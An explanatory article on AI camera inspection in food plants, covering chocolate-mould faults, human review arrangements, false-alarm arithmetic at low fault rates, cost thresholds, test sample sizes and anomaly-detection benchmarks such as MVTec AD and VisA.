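# AI-assisted visual inspection in food manufacturing: what it catches, what it misses, and how people work with it

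## What is inspected on a food line and how a camera system decides

AI-assisted visual inspection in food manufacturing uses cameras and trained image models to find faulty products and packs before they leave the factory. The cameras hang over conveyor belts, moulds or packing machines, and software checks each picture for faults. Some systems reject items automatically, and others advise a worker, who decides. The practice grew out of manual inspection, which food plants still rely on heavily. Inspectors tire and differ in their judgments. Piovano, Verna and colleagues (2026) add in *Multi-scenario decision framework for AI model selection in food visual inspection* that plants often measure quality at widely spaced intervals, so faulty products can reach consumers between checks. A camera can photograph every item.

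A fault is any deviation from the product or packaging standard that should lead to rejection. Quality faults spoil an item's appearance or value, while safety faults can injure or sicken someone. Manufacturers set their own standards, at least for appearance, so a scratch may be acceptable on a cheap wafer but not on an expensive praline.

### From the mould to the wrapped pack

Filled chocolate bars are made in moulds that go round the line repeatedly, and residue left in a mould can spoil the next bar. Häseler (2024), in *Bi-Ber*, a profile of a small German maker of inspection systems, describes cameras that find residues as small as 1 mm² in the empty moulds by comparing their colour or brightness with that of a clean mould. An advertorial for the same company, sweets processing's *Bi-Ber* (2025), adds that the computer then signals the line to discharge the dirty mould.

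In the process that the machine maker Bühler describes, a tunnel warms the mould so that trapped air doesn't leave marks on the glossy surface. A depositing machine then doses the chocolate and filling. At this step, a cavity can end up half full or a filling can leak through its shell. Vertical shaking drives air out of the liquid mass, and any air that remains forms bubbles or holes. After cooling, a twisting station loosens the solid bars, the line turns the mould over, and pneumatic hammers knock the bars out. A bar that sticks in the mould can crack.

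*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) used laboratory images of chocolate moulds with six types of fault: hair, nut fragments, air bubbles, fractures, imprints and scratches. Hair and nut fragments can land on the chocolate wherever the line is open. Most of the six are quality faults, but a nut fragment in a bar whose label mentions no nuts is a safety fault because it can make an allergic person ill.

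Packaging defects include poor seals, torn or crushed packs, and wrong labels or dates. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) photographed 484 supermarket goods for *PKU-GoodsAD* and list deformation, surface damage and opened packs among the common defects. A perfect bar in the wrong wrapper can be dangerous if the printed ingredients omit an allergen, and it may force a recall.

The camera's position limits which of these faults it can record. A camera over the filled mould photographs what will become the underside of the bar. The glossy face is still pressed against the mould, any cracks from the hammers come later, and the seal has not been made. Covering all of these faults takes cameras at several points on the line.

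### The inspection chain

The trade magazine sweets processing (2023) describes a system at the Italian wafer maker Loacker that has nearly every part of a typical inspection system. The system inspects chocolate wafers while they are still in the mould.

Lighting comes first, because a camera system can only find a fault that differs from its surroundings in colour or shadow. At Loacker, two LED beams from the sides bring out surface texture and foreign objects. In the studies that Piovano and colleagues surveyed, a common arrangement puts the camera straight above the belt and two daylight lamps at 45 degrees. One set-up for observing baking used a blackout chamber. According to sweets processing (2025), weak light or low resolution hid some defects, particularly insect infestation, from a system for grading cocoa beans until its developers built a photo box that standardised the images.

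The camera also limits what the system can detect, because software cannot recover a fault that the sensor did not resolve. Loacker's system has two five-megapixel cameras, each covering half a mould, and software joins the halves. The smallest fault a camera can record depends on the area that each pixel covers. Ghimpeteanu, Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspectral Imaging for Identifying Foreign Objects on Pork Belly*, mounted their camera so that each pixel covered 0.47 mm of the belt. At that resolution, a contaminant of 1 mm² would fall on at least two pixels.

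The image model then decides whether the picture shows a fault. Older systems follow rules written by a programmer, such as rejecting any mould with a dark patch above a certain size. Such rules suit empty moulds, which should always look the same, but finished chocolates vary too much because their coatings differ and many visible deviations are harmless. A neural network instead learns its criteria from sample images. To train one for Loacker, the developers deliberately placed foreign objects, marked the affected pixels by hand and sorted the images by type of error. The software could also have learned from good samples alone and flagged anything that differed from them, but the developers expected labelled faults to make training faster and improve precision. Once the first product worked, each additional one took about twelve hours to set up.

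The model gives each piece a quality score *q*, and the line rejects the piece if *q* is below a threshold *t* set by the operator. A miss is a faulty piece with *q* ≥ *t*, and a false alarm is a sound piece with *q* < *t*. Raising *t* reduces misses but adds false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better images or a better model can reduce both at once.

Piovano and colleagues point out that a false alarm mostly wastes good product, whereas a missed safety fault can bring liability and a damaged reputation. Manufacturers therefore treat faults differently by severity. Loacker rejects holes, breakage, smeared coatings and leaking fillings outright but is more tolerant of air bubbles and scratches. Rothkopf and Oehm (2025), in *IVV Dresden/Freising*, describe an assistance system that can sort products into A-goods, B-goods and rejects, using two boundaries instead of one.

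All this has to happen at the speed of the line. Loacker's moulds move on every two seconds, and the software evaluates up to 54 pictures a second, a figure that fits a mould of 108 cavities, the most that Häseler mentions. Piovano and colleagues express the constraint as throughput efficiency:

TE = min(1, FPS of the model / FPS the line needs)

A model that handles 40 frames per second (FPS) on a line that needs 50 has a TE of 0.8, so inspection is the bottleneck. A more accurate but slower model can therefore be the worse choice.

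For every position in the mould, Loacker's system sends a pass or fail signal to the line controller, which acknowledges it. The line removes rejected wafers as soon as they leave the mould. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a design for inspecting industrial surfaces, stores the results of each inspection, which can help a plant trace a fault to its origin. Many visual systems only reject faulty products. According to *Praline Digital*, a project at Fraunhofer IVV, the German research institute behind Rothkopf and Oehm's system, this leaves the cause in place and the same fault returns. The project's software links typical fault images to likely causes and gives the operator repair instructions.

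### Finding a fault and judging it

Inspection involves two easily confused tasks. Localisation is finding where in an image a deviation lies, and identification is deciding what it is and whether it counts as a fault.

The inspection task that Müller and colleagues used was almost purely one of localisation. Each mould held 81 chocolate bars in three rows, and a fault was a mark of about 20 by 20 pixels in a picture of 1180 by 615, roughly one part in 1,800. A hairline crack takes effort to find in such a picture but almost none to judge, because the product standard in that task counted every deviation as a fault.

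A dark speck on a pale, seeded biscuit is easy to see, but it could be a seed, a burnt crumb, a bit of rubber from the belt or part of an insect. The biscuit has dozens of dark specks that belong there, so a model that locates every speck must still identify the ones that don't. Nuts pose the same problem. In a trade article by Grewal, editor of the magazine *Kennedy's Confection*, Stephan Strelen, the head of an inspection company, says ordinary colour images cannot distinguish brown shell from brown nuts.

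Müller and colleagues mention that a chocolate's filling can show through its coating to varying degrees, and someone has to decide how much is too much. Müller and Knoll, in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, treat the verdict on a flawed bar as depending on subjective criteria, with no correct answer to check it against.

How hard localisation is depends largely on the layout. A structured image is one whose layout is the same every time, such as a mould with bars in fixed rows. Software can cut it into known positions and compare each with a sound example. Several things destroy that order:

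- Overlap. In a set of test images for inspection software that Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, published, walnuts lie on top of one another, so a missing edge may be a break or just another nut in front.
- Clutter and varied poses. Müller and colleagues cite airport luggage, where objects lie in a jumble and at odd angles. Loose sweets on a belt come close to this.
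- Natural variation in the product. No two cheese wheels look alike, and each changes as it ripens, which is why the software firm MVTec reports that fixed rules worked poorly for a cheese inspection system.

Size alone doesn't explain how hard a fault is to detect. *SuperAD* (2025), a paper on a detection method, describes plastic specks in that same test set that take up less than 0.1% of a picture of rice. The faults in the chocolate moulds were even smaller relative to the image, at about 0.06%. But rice grains fall differently in every picture, so there is no fixed image of sound rice to compare against.

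Many systems also show where they found something with a highlight, a box or heatmap marking the image area on which the AI's decision supposedly rests. Object detectors, such as the ones Piovano and colleagues compared, produce a box as part of their result. A model that only sorts whole images into faulty and sound needs a separate algorithm to work out the area afterwards, and Müller and colleagues note that different algorithms can produce strikingly different highlights for the same model. When a highlight is misplaced, the AI has correctly classified the image as faulty, but the highlight marks a sound area instead of the real fault.

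### Who makes the decision

A factory can let the AI reject items on its own, as Loacker did for one product in 2023. Nobody looks at the individual pieces any more, so any faulty item the AI misses leaves the factory, which is called an escape, unless a later check stops it. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) describe people's work shifting towards making decisions, defining corrective actions in production and refining the inspection criteria.

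In another arrangement, a person reviews what the AI flags. During validation at Loacker, employees checked all the products that the AI rated as doubtful. This saves sound items from being discarded and can catch a faulty one that scored near the threshold. It can't catch a faulty item that the AI confidently passes, because the reviewer never sees it. Although most items on a line are sound, Müller and colleagues observe that someone who sees only pre-selected images may find a high proportion of them faulty.

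In the third arrangement, a person decides on every item and the AI gives advice, which can be a verdict alone, a score, or a verdict with a highlight. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) studied this arrangement at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where workers judged products with the help of a quality score or a heatmap. The worker has a chance to correct the AI's misses as well as its false alarms, but must look at every item, which is the labour the factory hoped to save. A worker who passes a faulty item makes an omission error, whatever the AI advised. Müller and colleagues use "miss" and "false alarm" only for the machine's errors, to keep them separate from the worker's.

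A plant may use more than one of these arrangements at a time. At Loacker, the AI was inspecting one product while still running in parallel with human inspection on two others. The Austrian company Eberle says in *AI meets cheese production* that its customer can classify cheese images through the warehouse software, but that Eberle is aiming for full automation.

### What a surface camera cannot record

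An ordinary colour camera records light reflected from the surface. It can find mould once a visible patch has grown, but bacteria on a clean-looking bar don't show in the picture. Laboratory methods can detect such contamination, including the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA until there is enough to measure. *Hyperspectral Imaging for Foreign Matter Detection in Foods* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods destroy the sample, take a long time and test only a single point. They therefore cannot screen every bar.

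Colour cameras also miss objects inside the product and some on its surface. Strelen tells Grewal that colour images reveal foreign particles only where the particles are visible and differ in colour from the food, so white plastic in white chocolate goes undetected. Ghimpeteanu and colleagues found the same problem on pork, where some plastic looks nearly identical to a blood stain on fat. They used a hyperspectral camera, which measures reflected light in many narrow wavelength bands (224 in their case) and can separate materials that look alike. It still detects little below the surface, because near-infrared light does not penetrate far. Li and colleagues describe a variant with the lamp and the camera on opposite sides of the food, which can detect foreign matter inside it.

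Other instruments can detect objects inside food, but they have limits too. Metal detectors find only metal, and Ghimpeteanu and colleagues note that they have trouble with small fragments in meat. X-ray machines respond to density, so stones, glass and metal stand out but wood and many plastics do not. *Detection of Low-Density Foreign Objects in Infant Snacks* addresses this problem because such objects pose a particular risk to infants, who lack back teeth and chew poorly. Terahertz imaging, which uses radiation between microwaves and infrared, is one possible way to detect them. *Recent Developments and Applications of Terahertz Spectroscopy in Food Analysis* describes a test that detected tea stalks and insects among tea leaves, though Ghimpeteanu and colleagues consider the technique slow, expensive and sensitive to noise.

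The supplier Detectamet explains in *Beyond Metal* that foil interferes with ordinary metal detectors, so foil-wrapped bars have to go through the detector before they are wrapped. To find metal that gets in at the wrapping machine, the plant needs a special detector that works through foil, and these are often less sensitive.

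## What calculation shows when faults are rare

In mass production, the fault rate, meaning the share of items that are faulty before inspection, can easily fall below 1%, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026). One data set the paper lists, from a Bosch production line, covers 1,183,747 parts, of which 0.6% were faulty. At such rates, even an inspection system with excellent performance figures can raise mostly false alarms, and a second check can let through more faults than it stops.

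In an illustrative run of 100,000 chocolate bars, 100 are faulty, a rate of 0.1%. The AI catches 98% of the faulty bars and flags 1% of the sound ones. The numbers are round for easy arithmetic and are not measurements from a real line.

### Why most flags are false alarms

The AI flags 98 of the 100 faulty bars and misses 2. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 sound bars, which is 999. That makes 1,097 flagged bars, of which only 98, about 9%, are faulty. In general,

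share of flags that are real = f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·a)

where f is the fault rate, s the share of faults that the AI catches and a the share of sound items that it flags. A false alarm rate of 1% sounds small, but it applies to a group 999 times as large as the faulty one. If 1% of the bars were faulty, the same AI would be right in about half of its flags. If only 0.01% were, it would be right in about one flag in a hundred.

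This is why a good result on a test set full of faults is a poor guide to how many flags will be correct on a production line. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), roughly four-fifths of the test kernels were defective. The best system caught 79.4% of the defective kernels and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the sound ones, so about 98% of its flags were correct. If only 0.1% of kernels were defective and those two rates stayed the same, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

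Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 98 real faults. *A Novel Inspection System For Variable Data Printing Using Deep Learning* (2020), a paper on checking printed sheets, warns that even this rate can annoy operators enough that they ignore the system or switch it off.

### Reviewing the bars that the AI flags

To avoid throwing away 999 good bars, a plant can have a person check each flagged bar and make the final decision. Suppose this reviewer recognises 90% of the real faults and clears 95% of the sound bars. About 949 sound bars go back to the line and 50 are still thrown away. Of the 98 faulty bars, the reviewer rejects about 88 and clears about 10. With these 10 omission errors added to the 2 bars that the AI missed, escapes rise to about 12.

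Even a very good reviewer would add some escapes. Someone who sees only flagged bars can turn a rejection into a pass, but never a pass into a rejection. That helps the sound bars and can only harm the check on faulty ones. Medical statisticians call this the AND rule, because both tests must be positive before anyone acts. With the formulas in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, the example gives:

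- share of faulty bars rejected = 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%
- share of sound bars passed = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 99.95%

Electronics factories have the same problem. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) describe workers who re-inspect circuit boards flagged by a camera system and often find nothing wrong. Pfab and Rothering tested models that dismiss false alarms before the boards reach the workers, aiming to dismiss at least 40% of the false alarms but no more than 1% of the real defects. The reviewer of the chocolate bars dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real defects, ten times the limit in that study.

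### Checking the bars that the AI passes

A person who checks the passed bars instead can find the AI's misses but can't reverse its rejections. A checker who recognises 90% of faults would catch 1.8 of the 2 missed bars on average, leaving 0.2 escapes, or one in every 500,000 bars.

Checking the 98,903 unflagged bars as well would take 55 hours at two seconds a bar, compared with 37 minutes for the flagged bars. A checker who wrongly rejected 5% of the sound bars would also throw away another 4,945 of them, though people may make fewer of these mistakes on bars that don't look suspicious.

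| Arrangement | Bars a person looks at | Sound bars rejected | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AI rejects alone | 0 | 999 | 2 |
| Person reviews flagged bars | 1,097 | 50 | 11.8 |
| Person checks passed bars | 98,903 | 5,944 | 0.2 |

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a real case in which people look only at flagged images. The system, at the physics laboratory CERN, found 97.46% of the anomalous images, with a false alarm rate of 6.25%. People did not have to look at about 85% of all images, including the anomalous ones the system missed.

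The figure of 0.2 escapes comes from multiplying the two miss rates, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. That is correct only if the faults that the AI misses are no harder for the person than other faults. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. They write the chance that both miss a cancer as

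P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the machine and the person tend to make errors on the same cases, and negative when each tends to do well on the cases the other gets wrong.

Suppose 90 of the 100 faults are plain and 10 are faint. The AI misses 2 of the faint faults and none of the plain ones. The person working alone would miss 8 of the faint faults and 2 of the plain ones. Their overall miss rates are still 2% and 10%, but the person has only a 20% chance of catching each faint fault that the AI missed, so an average of 1.6 faulty bars escape instead of 0.2.

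*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of this overlap. A stool test for bowel cancer was positive in nine of ten patients who had the disease. If a repeat test's misses had been independent of the first's, the two together would have caught 99% of cancers. Instead the repeat missed the same patient, and the combined figure stayed at 90%. Ten patients are too few to measure the overlap precisely, but the result shows that a second check can fail to catch anything the first one missed.

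On a food line, this can happen when the checker works from the same photograph as the AI. If the fault doesn't show in the photograph, both will miss it. A second camera angle, or a check of the actual bar, gives the checker a better chance of finding it.

Overlap has the opposite effect when a person reviews flagged bars. The AI has already missed some of the hardest faults, so the reviewer recognises more of the faults it did flag. With the plain and faint faults above, about 10.4 bars escape instead of 11.8.

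Strigini and colleagues also considered a reader who sees the machine's marks while deciding. In their numerical example, a tenth of the cases were difficult. Cutting the machine's misses on the easy cases to a tenth lowered the joint miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers handled most of those cases well without help. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. A plant that pairs an AI with a person may therefore gain more from training images of faults its staff overlook than from more images of obvious ones.

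### When to reject a doubtful bar

Reviewing the flagged bars saved 949 good bars and let about 10 more faulty ones escape. Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Let c_r be the cost of rejecting a sound item, c_m the cost of an escape, and p the probability that a particular bar is faulty. Rejecting the bar costs (1 − p)·c_r on average, because the plant loses c_r only if the bar was sound. Passing it costs p·c_m on average. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

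p·c_m > (1 − p)·c_r

Adding p·c_r to both sides and dividing by c_r + c_m gives

p > c_r / (c_r + c_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for decisions between two classes. The costs need not be money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. Elkan warns that people often measure the costs from different starting points. A plant can avoid this by counting every rejection as zero. Then c_r is what the plant would have earned from a sound bar, and c_m is what it loses when a faulty one reaches a customer.

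If a bar is worth 50 cents and a missed scratch costs the plant perhaps another 50 cents, averaging occasional refunds over all the scratched bars sold, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If a missed glass fragment costs €10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000.

These thresholds lead to different decisions about the same flagged bars. Before review, a flagged bar has a 9% chance of being faulty. That chance rises to about 64% if the reviewer confirms the fault and falls to about 1% if the reviewer clears the bar. When the faults are scratches, the plant should reject the confirmed bars and sell the cleared ones. Rejecting every flagged bar would cost more than selling them all, because 9% is well below the 50% threshold. When the faults are glass, the plant should reject every flagged bar, because even a cleared bar's chance of being faulty is 200 times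 the threshold. Selling cleared bars stops being worthwhile when an escape costs more than about 97 times as much as a rejected sound bar, since review saves 97 sound bars for each extra escape.

A plant would have to repeat the calculation for each type of fault. Glass is much rarer than scratches, so a flag for glass is more likely to be false. Missing a piece of glass costs more than missing a scratch, but that only partly offsets the higher share of false flags.

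Review also costs wages. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates the most a review can cost and still be worthwhile. If an escape costs as much as 20 good bars, the reviewer in the example saves a net 753 good bars' worth. That justifies paying up to about 34 cents for each of the 1,097 looks. Two seconds of a worker's time costs much less, so in this example the escapes matter more than the wages.

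Setting the threshold *t* at c_m / (c_r + c_m) works only if the quality score *q* is the true probability that a piece is sound, and a model's score often isn't. Singh and colleagues note that fixed thresholds of this kind fail when a model is overconfident.

The fault rate in the training images can also distort the score. Developers often train on equal numbers of faulty and sound images, because a model trained on few faults learns little about them. Elkan's correction for a changed fault rate reduces a probability of 90%, correct for an equal mix, to about 0.9% on a line where one bar in a thousand is faulty.

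Plants can also set the threshold by trial, but small samples make the result unstable. In the hazelnut study, the best threshold for one system ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 depending on which kernels the researchers used to choose it. They recommend setting it again on batches that represent real production.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. A system that passes every bar judges the 99,900 sound ones correctly and scores 99.9%. The AI in the example judges 98 faulty and 98,901 sound bars correctly and scores only 99.0%. Adding the reviewer raises the score to 99.94%, the highest of the three, even though six times as many faulty bars escape as with the AI alone. Accuracy mostly measures false alarms here because sound bars far outnumber faulty ones.

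Pfab and Rothering found that two of four earlier studies on dismissing false alarms relied mainly on accuracy, although real defects are rare in such data. They prefer to report the share of defects that slip through and the share of false alarms that the model removes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the pass rate for sound items, is fairer than plain accuracy because a system that passes everything scores only 50%. But it can still hide how many defects a system misses. The best hazelnut system had a balanced accuracy of 86.3% and let about one defective kernel in five through.

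Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. It does not depend on the threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.974, close to the maximum of 1. At the threshold Deng set, the detector flagged only 70.7% of the small point defects, and this figure ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which sound images Deng used to set it up.

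### How many faulty test pieces a claim needs

Suppose a supplier says that its system misses fewer than 1% of faults. The buyer puts n faulty pieces through the system and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99^n. To support the claim at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

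To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of faulty pieces, the buyer must test 299 faulty pieces without a miss. If the system misses one, the buyer needs 473. Deng calculates the same 299 for false alarms, using images of sound pieces. Drug safety specialists use an approximation called the rule of three, in which n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pieces without a failure.

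Smaller tests are weak evidence. If an AI catches all 50 faulty pieces in a test, the result supports only the claim that its miss rate is below about 6%. The AI in the example, which misses 2% of faults, would catch all 50 about 36% of the time.

Faulty pieces are much harder to collect than sound ones. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a plant would have to make about 299,000 bars to get 299 faulty ones, and it would need a reliable way to find them. Natural examples of a specific hazard such as glass are too rare to wait for, so plants make faulty pieces on purpose, as Loacker's developers did with foreign objects.

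### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the test faults resemble the real ones. If all 299 test pieces have plain faults, like the 90 in the earlier example, and the AI catches every one, the supplier can claim a miss rate below 1%. But if a tenth of the faults on the line are faint and the AI misses 2% of all faults, that claim is false. Adding more test pieces with plain faults would make the false claim look stronger.

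Wheat and colleagues point out that some defects are hard to reproduce artificially, and that making one on purpose requires knowing what to look for. A hair that a technician lays on the middle of a bar may be easier to find than one half buried in the coating, and plants don't make test pieces for faults they have never seen.

The mix of easy and difficult test pieces affects the miss rate even when each piece is realistic. In the X-ray example by Strigini and colleagues, the joint miss rate was 23.5% in a trial where a fifth of the cases were difficult and 18.9% in practice, where a tenth were, although the machine and the reader were the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which discusses systems that detect people on railway tracks, treats a detection rate as applying to one expected operating environment. By the same reasoning, a miss rate measured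 on milk chocolate in March may not hold for dark chocolate under a new lamp in June.

The sample-size formula also assumes that the test pieces are independent. Three hundred photographs of the same scratched bar count as little more than one piece. Deng notes that his guarantee doesn't cover conditions that change after the test, or items that resemble each other because they come from the same batch. Faults on a food line often come in clusters, since one dirty mould can spoil a bar each time it goes round.

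The reviewer's 90% and 95% are also assumptions, and the example keeps them fixed however many bars arrive. Loacker's software can evaluate 54 pictures a second. At that speed, the AI would check 100,000 bars in about half an hour and flag one every 1.7 seconds. A person working at that pace, and finding nothing wrong with nine bars in ten, may not keep recognising 90% of the faults.

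## Tests of fault detectors on stored images

The 98% catch rate in the chocolate example was an assumption. Researchers usually measure real catch rates by running a detector over stored images in which people have already marked the faults. This lets them compare models on the same pictures without stopping a production line. Most of these tests use either supervised detectors, which learn from pictures of faults, or anomaly detectors, which learn only from pictures of sound products.

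### Supervised detectors

To train a supervised detector, people draw a box round each relevant object in the training pictures and name its class. In *Design and Simulation of an Automated system for quality control*, Vera González, Chuquimarca Jiménez and colleagues (2024) did this for a small rig that sorts tuna cans with a robotic arm. Their classes included misplaced easy-open rings, flaws in the sealed edge and missing labels. They drew boxes for missing labels so that the model could learn to detect the absence as a fault.

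During training, the network predicts boxes and classes for a picture. The software measures how far these are from the human labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. Vera González and colleagues went through their training pictures 200 times. Given a new picture, the trained network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

YOLO-family detectors ("You Only Look Once") predict all the boxes in a single pass, which makes them fast. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

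The detector locates a fault with a box and identifies it with a class, but only for the classes in its training labels. A detector trained on hairs and scratches has no class for a plastic splinter, so it may draw no box and pass the bar as sound. *Real IAD*, a 2024 paper on industrial images, reports that supervised detection performs much worse on defects that are rare in the training set or missing from it.

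### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector needs no pictures of faults. PatchCore, a widely used one, works in four steps:

1. A network that learned from ordinary photographs converts each small patch of each sound training image into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
2. The software stores these lists in a memory bank.
3. For a new image, it converts the patches in the same way and looks up the most similar entry in the bank for each.
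4. The distance to that entry is the patch's anomaly score, and the highest patch score becomes the score of the whole image.

In symbols, with φ(p) for the numbers describing patch p and M for the memory bank:

score(image) = max over p of ( min over m in M of ‖φ(p) − m‖ )

Other anomaly detectors learn to reconstruct sound images and measure how badly they reconstruct a new one.

The map of patch scores shows where a possible fault is, and a plant can highlight that area for a worker. But the map doesn't identify the fault. A high score means only that a patch is unlike any in the bank, which is true of both a crack and a redesigned wrapper. In *Kaputt*, Höfer, Henning and colleagues (2025) tested anomaly detectors on pictures of goods from Amazon's warehouses and found that the detectors flagged new viewpoints, background noise and changed packaging.

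Jagt's master's thesis, *Anomaly Detection for Cluttered, Multi-Instance E-grocery Stock Containers* (2026), written with the online grocer Picnic, is about detecting leaks, open packs and wrong products. A wrong product can be in perfect condition, so the software can recognise the fault only if it has a record of what belongs in the container.

### Scoring the boxes

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that mark real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it flags. Calculating either requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted box overlaps the box drawn by a person, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

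Suppose a picture of a mould with 81 bars contains four faulty bars, each with a fault of 20 by 20 pixels. The detector draws five boxes of the same size:

- The first sits exactly on a fault, so its IoU is 1.
- The second is off by 3 pixels to the right and 3 down. The boxes share 17 × 17 = 289 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 289 = 511, so the IoU is 0.57.
- The third is off by 5 pixels in both directions. The boxes share 225 pixels and cover 575, so the IoU is 0.39.
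- The other two lie on sound bars, and the fourth fault has no box.

| Rule for a correct box | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of at least 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 25% |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 50% |
| Box lies on a faulty bar | 3 of 5 | 60% | 75% |

A line that throws away whole bars needs only the loosest rule. Under the stricter rules, the third box counts as a false alarm and its fault as a miss, even though the line would have rejected the right bar.

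Lowering the confidence cut-off adds boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. The common score mAP@50 requires boxes to have an IoU of at least 0.5. The stricter mAP@50–95 averages the results for ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The tuna detector scored 0.979 on mAP@50 and 0.763 on mAP@50–95, so its boxes were mostly in the right place but often fitted loosely. Vera González and colleagues split their images into training and validation sets, with no separate test set, so both scores may be optimistic.

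### Scoring the marked areas

An anomaly detector marks pixels instead of drawing boxes, and counting correct pixels favours large faults. If a picture contains a smear of 900 pixels and a speck of 100, a detector that marks 810 pixels of the smear and none of the speck finds 81% of the faulty pixels. Its average over the two faults is only 45%, because it finds 90% of the smear and 0% of the speck. The region-level score AU-PRO is based on the average over faults. It is the area under a curve that plots this average against the share of fault-free pixels wrongly marked, up to a limit such as 5% of those pixels.

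A detector can look good on one score and poor on another. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), which re-tested a recent anomaly detector, reports a pixel-level AUROC of 96.7%, an AUROC of 75.5% for sorting whole images, and an AU-PRO with the 5% limit of 49.3%, all on the same pictures of walnuts. Most pixels show no fault and are easy to score correctly, which inflates the pixel-level AUROC.

### Why a fixed layout helps a machine

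In structured images taken under constant light, fault-free patches closely match entries in the memory bank and get low scores, so developers can set a threshold low enough to catch even small faults. Images of loose products contain fault-free patches unlike any in the training images, and these get high scores too. Developers then have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and small faults score below it.

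PatchCore's scoring makes the problem worse, because a single odd patch is enough to flag a whole picture. Suppose a picture has 1,000 patches and each sound patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. Then about 9.5% of sound pictures (1 − 0.9999^1000) raise a false alarm. Lowering that to 1% requires a chance of 1 in 100,000 per patch.

The older public image sets are mostly tidy. In MVTec AD, which includes hazelnuts among its 15 categories, almost all objects are roughly aligned. The best detectors reach an AUROC of 99.9% on it, and *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025) describes it as almost perfectly solved. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the objects and their faults but replaced the plain backgrounds with random textures. The scores of popular detectors fell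 by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

The VisA image set allows a more direct comparison for food because it has two sets of macaroni pictures, Macaroni1 and Macaroni2, each with 1,000 sound images, 100 faulty ones and seven types of fault. The pieces in Macaroni2 vary greatly in position and pose, according to *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation* (2022), which introduced VisA. *CCAD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.785 for PatchCore on Macaroni1 and 0.472 on Macaroni2, which is slightly worse than guessing. Under the very strict false alarm limit in *AUPIMO* (2024), PatchCore found practically none of the faults in Macaroni2.

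Newer detectors have nearly closed this gap. In the comparison in *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering* (2025), a detector from 2022 scored 95.9% on Macaroni1 and 79.1% on Macaroni2, while one from 2025 scored 97.8% and 95.7%. *CCAD* lists a detector that did better on the scattered macaroni of Macaroni2 than on Macaroni1. How much varied positions hinder detection therefore depends on the method.

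Locating the faults remains much harder than sorting the pictures. The same 2025 detector had a pixel-level average precision of only 30.2% on Macaroni1 and 24.5% on Macaroni2. Locating faults accurately matters on a line where one picture shows several pieces and the machine should remove only the faulty one.

Heckler-Kram and colleagues built MVTec AD 2, the set with the overlapping walnuts and the plastic in rice, because the best detectors were within one percentage point of each other on the older sets. In 2025, leading methods averaged less than 60% AU-PRO on it. The training pictures show only sound products, and MVTec notes that they may not include some of the lighting in the test pictures. *SuperADD* (2026) describes a later entry in a competition on this set. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.7% on walnuts, 73.3% on rice, 54.7% on fruit jelly and 0% on cans.

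The order of these results doesn't follow how the products were arranged. The faults on the cans were so fine that people could barely see them, and no arrangement of the cans would have made up for that. According to *SuperAD*, a detector inspecting fruit jelly has to judge whether the mix of ingredients is plausible.

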